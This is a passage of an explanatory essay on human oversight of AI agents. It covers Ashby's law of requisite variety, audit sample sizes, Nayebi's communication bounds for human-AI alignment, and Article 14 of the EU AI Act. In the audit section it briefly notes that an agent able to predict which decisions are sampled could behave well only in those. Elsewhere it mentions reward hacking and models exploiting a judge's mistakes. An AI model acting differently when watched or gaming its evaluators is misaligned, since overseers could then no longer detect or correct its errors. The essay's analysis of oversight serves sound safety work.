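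*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to AI agents. It argues that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because the variety of agents' behaviour grows rapidly with their number, tools and autonomy, while the variety a person can handle stays fixed. This follows from Ashby's theorem only if the table meets his condition. A spending cap on a card violates that condition because every attempt to overspend has the same outcome, no overspending.

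Ashby left such tables out of his basic theorem because they make the regulator's game too easy, then extended the theorem to cover them. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(k × c). When one response defeats all 1,000 ways of overspending, k is 1,000 and that response is enough. Ashby contrasted a tortoise's shell, which stops many kinds of blow without telling them apart, with a fencer, who must watch for each attack and parry it. *The CASE Framework* also recommends reducing what agents can do and giving people better tools. It adds that overseers must have enough capacity for the busiest moment, not just the average one.

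The overseer still has to match whatever variety the cap allows. If the company also wants the agent to buy the right supplies, someone needs one response to toner for the wrong printer and another to a chair that is too low. The more precisely the overseer wants to control the outcome, the more responses they need. The responses must also come in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and counts only what it will do towards the variety Ashby's law requires. By this standard, a stop button adds nothing to the overseer's variety if the person in charge of it is asleep when the agent acts.

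Critics doubt that we can learn much about the world from Ashby's law of requisite variety. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to overlook options. Ashby himself wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns how one can arrange entries in a table. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, which is usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in complicated surroundings. The law therefore can't show that human overseers are outmatched until someone works out which of an agent's actions need different responses.

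### How many decisions to audit

A limit doesn't tell the overseer what the agent does within it. To find out, the overseer can audit a random sample of decisions. Suppose that a share p of the decisions are bad, and that an auditor draws n of them at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of missing the bad ones, so the chance that all n miss them is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision, this must be no more than 5%:

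(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small

If one decision in 10,000 is bad, the auditor needs 29,956 draws, or about 30,000.

| Share of decisions that are bad | Decisions to audit | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

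The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, so the same number of audits works for an agent that makes a million decisions a year and for one that makes a billion. But the overseer may need to detect a lower rate of bad decisions when there are more of them. An overseer who can tolerate ten bad decisions a year must detect a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the first agent, which takes about 300,000 audits, and 1 in 100 million for the second, which takes about 300 million.

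Finding one bad decision also leaves the others in place. If 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, an audit of 30,000 finds three on average and misses 97. This may be enough if the auditor can use those three to correct the agent and the company can afford the losses from the rest. But the audit can't protect against a decision that does irreparable harm the first time.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad decision in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the sample must be twice as large, about 60,000 decisions instead of 30,000. If the auditor recognises none, no sample is large enough. Missed bad decisions can be a serious problem, because people accepted more wrong answers from a model after developers had trained it on human approval.

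Sampling gives the overseer more time for each check. If an agent makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour day, a reviewer who looks at all of them has one second for each. A reviewer who draws 16 has half an hour for each, which may be enough to work through reasoning that can't be checked in one second. But 16 draws give a 95% chance of finding a bad decision only if at least 17% of the decisions are bad.

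The auditor must also be able to sample any of the agent's decisions. Then it doesn't matter whether the bad ones are spread out or bunched together. The method fails if they are concentrated where nobody samples. For example, an auditor who samples payments from the accounting system will never find a fraud the agent commits with gift cards if the system doesn't record them. An agent that can tell which decisions the auditor will examine could also behave well only in those. Drawing the sample at random after the agent has acted makes this harder.

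A clean audit in March is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in April if the agent or its work has changed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues from Ashby's law that a one-off audit cannot be the only oversight of agents that keep producing new behaviour, though it describes this as an application of the law, not a proof.

### The cost of covering every case

People could try to make sure beforehand that they and the agent agree about what is good in every situation, instead of auditing its decisions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication this would take. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), explains the model using the example of a person and a robot.

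Alice and Rob face a task with D possible *states*, each a complete description of a situation. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a payment, D is 2^30, or about a billion. An objective, such as honesty or privacy, gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Alice and Rob start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns saying what score they expect, and each message lets the listener rule out states that do not fit it. They agree once their expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

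The model assumes that:

- the number of states is finite
- Alice and Rob know which states the other can tell apart at the start
- both update their beliefs rationally and want to reach agreement
- in the main results, they have unlimited computing power and their messages arrive without errors.

Nayebi describes this as a best case. If agreement is expensive here, it should be at least as expensive for real people and machines.

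For N agents, including people, and M objectives, Nayebi proves that some problems require on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever method the agents use. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

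messages. The D in the first term is the main difficulty, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles it. For a broad class of procedures in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves that the minimum also grows in proportion to D.

Nayebi's time bound is much worse for agents with limited computing power, who can score a given state, draw random samples from each other's beliefs, and exchange somewhat noisy messages. The bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents who start with the same beliefs, have one objective and accept very loose agreement (ε and δ are both 1/2), it is about 10^(1.9 × 10^13) operations. This is an upper bound on the time one procedure takes, so it doesn't show that agreement requires that much work. Part of it comes from requiring that the agents' conversation look roughly like one between perfect reasoners.

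The result most relevant to oversight is a lower bound for procedures that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by an amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to communicate. A difference of one in a million can therefore take about a million samples to find. The audit formula has the same form, with about 3/p draws needed to find a bad decision.

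Nayebi concludes that finite sampling leaves rare, high-loss states under-covered, and that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The mathematics supports the first claim, because any fixed number of samples can miss a state that is rare enough. The second claim goes beyond the model, whose agents are trying to agree, not looking for mistakes in how a judge scores their work. The lower bound also comes from a pair of agents built to make sampling fail. The debate-training experiments showed that real models do sometimes exploit a judge's mistakes, but whether a model will exploit a particular gap is an empirical question.

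Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating oversight on "safety-critical slices", the situations where mistakes matter most. Testers would search each slice for failures and set a separate error limit for it.

Suppose that 2,000 of a company's million payments go to accounts it has never paid before. An auditor could check all 2,000, plus 3,000 of the others at random, for a total of 5,000 checks instead of 30,000. But the random checks are likely to find fraud involving familiar accounts only if at least about one in 1,000 payments to those accounts is fraudulent. The method therefore depends on knowing where the worst losses could occur, which is difficult if the agent can find options that people haven't imagined.

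### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require people to check every decision. It requires the providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
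- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as some in education and the justice system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many AI agents do not count as high-risk, so Article 14 will not cover them.

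A bounded observer can learn an agent's general limits from tests and records of past failures without following any of its decisions. Judging a particular output may be harder. The observer can read "refund $4,000 to this customer" but might need the whole history of the complaint to tell whether the refund is justified.

Overriding the refund takes one click, but the overseer needs a reason to do it, which could be as simple as a rule that every refund over $1,000 needs a second opinion. Stopping an agent requires even less understanding, but it has to happen in time. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill-switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that it may be impossible to return a system to an earlier state after an irreversible action. They call it naive to assume that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and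 that it is always technically possible to stop or reverse it.

Others think such duties are workable if people don't expect too much of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several layers of safety, meant to reduce risks enough for a specific task. It works if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests asking for confirmation before high-impact actions and adding an undo function where possible. While one action waits for approval, the agent could continue work that does not depend on it. For example, a payments agent could keep sorting invoices while a manager considers a large transfer. Oversight would then cause fewer delays, and companies would have less reason to cut it back.

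The opposite worry is that the duties will become a formality. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The Act may encourage this by requiring little of deployers, the companies that use AI systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement the specified measures. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign competent people to oversee it. A company might therefore meet its obligations even if it gives a trained employee far more approvals than anyone could consider carefully.

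Both views could be right about different workplaces. A trained person has a realistic chance of preventing harm when approving five large transfers a day, each of which the bank can reverse for 24 hours, but probably not when approving 500 irreversible ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. It recommends measuring how often overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers, instead of just noting that an approval step exists. *The CASE Framework* also calls for measuring the results of override drills.

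A regulator could ask a company how many planted errors its overseers caught last month, and how long they took to stop the agent in an unannounced drill. Article 14 sets no threshold for either. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the technical standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026, but the accuracy standard they discuss gives measurement methods without setting a minimum acceptable score.
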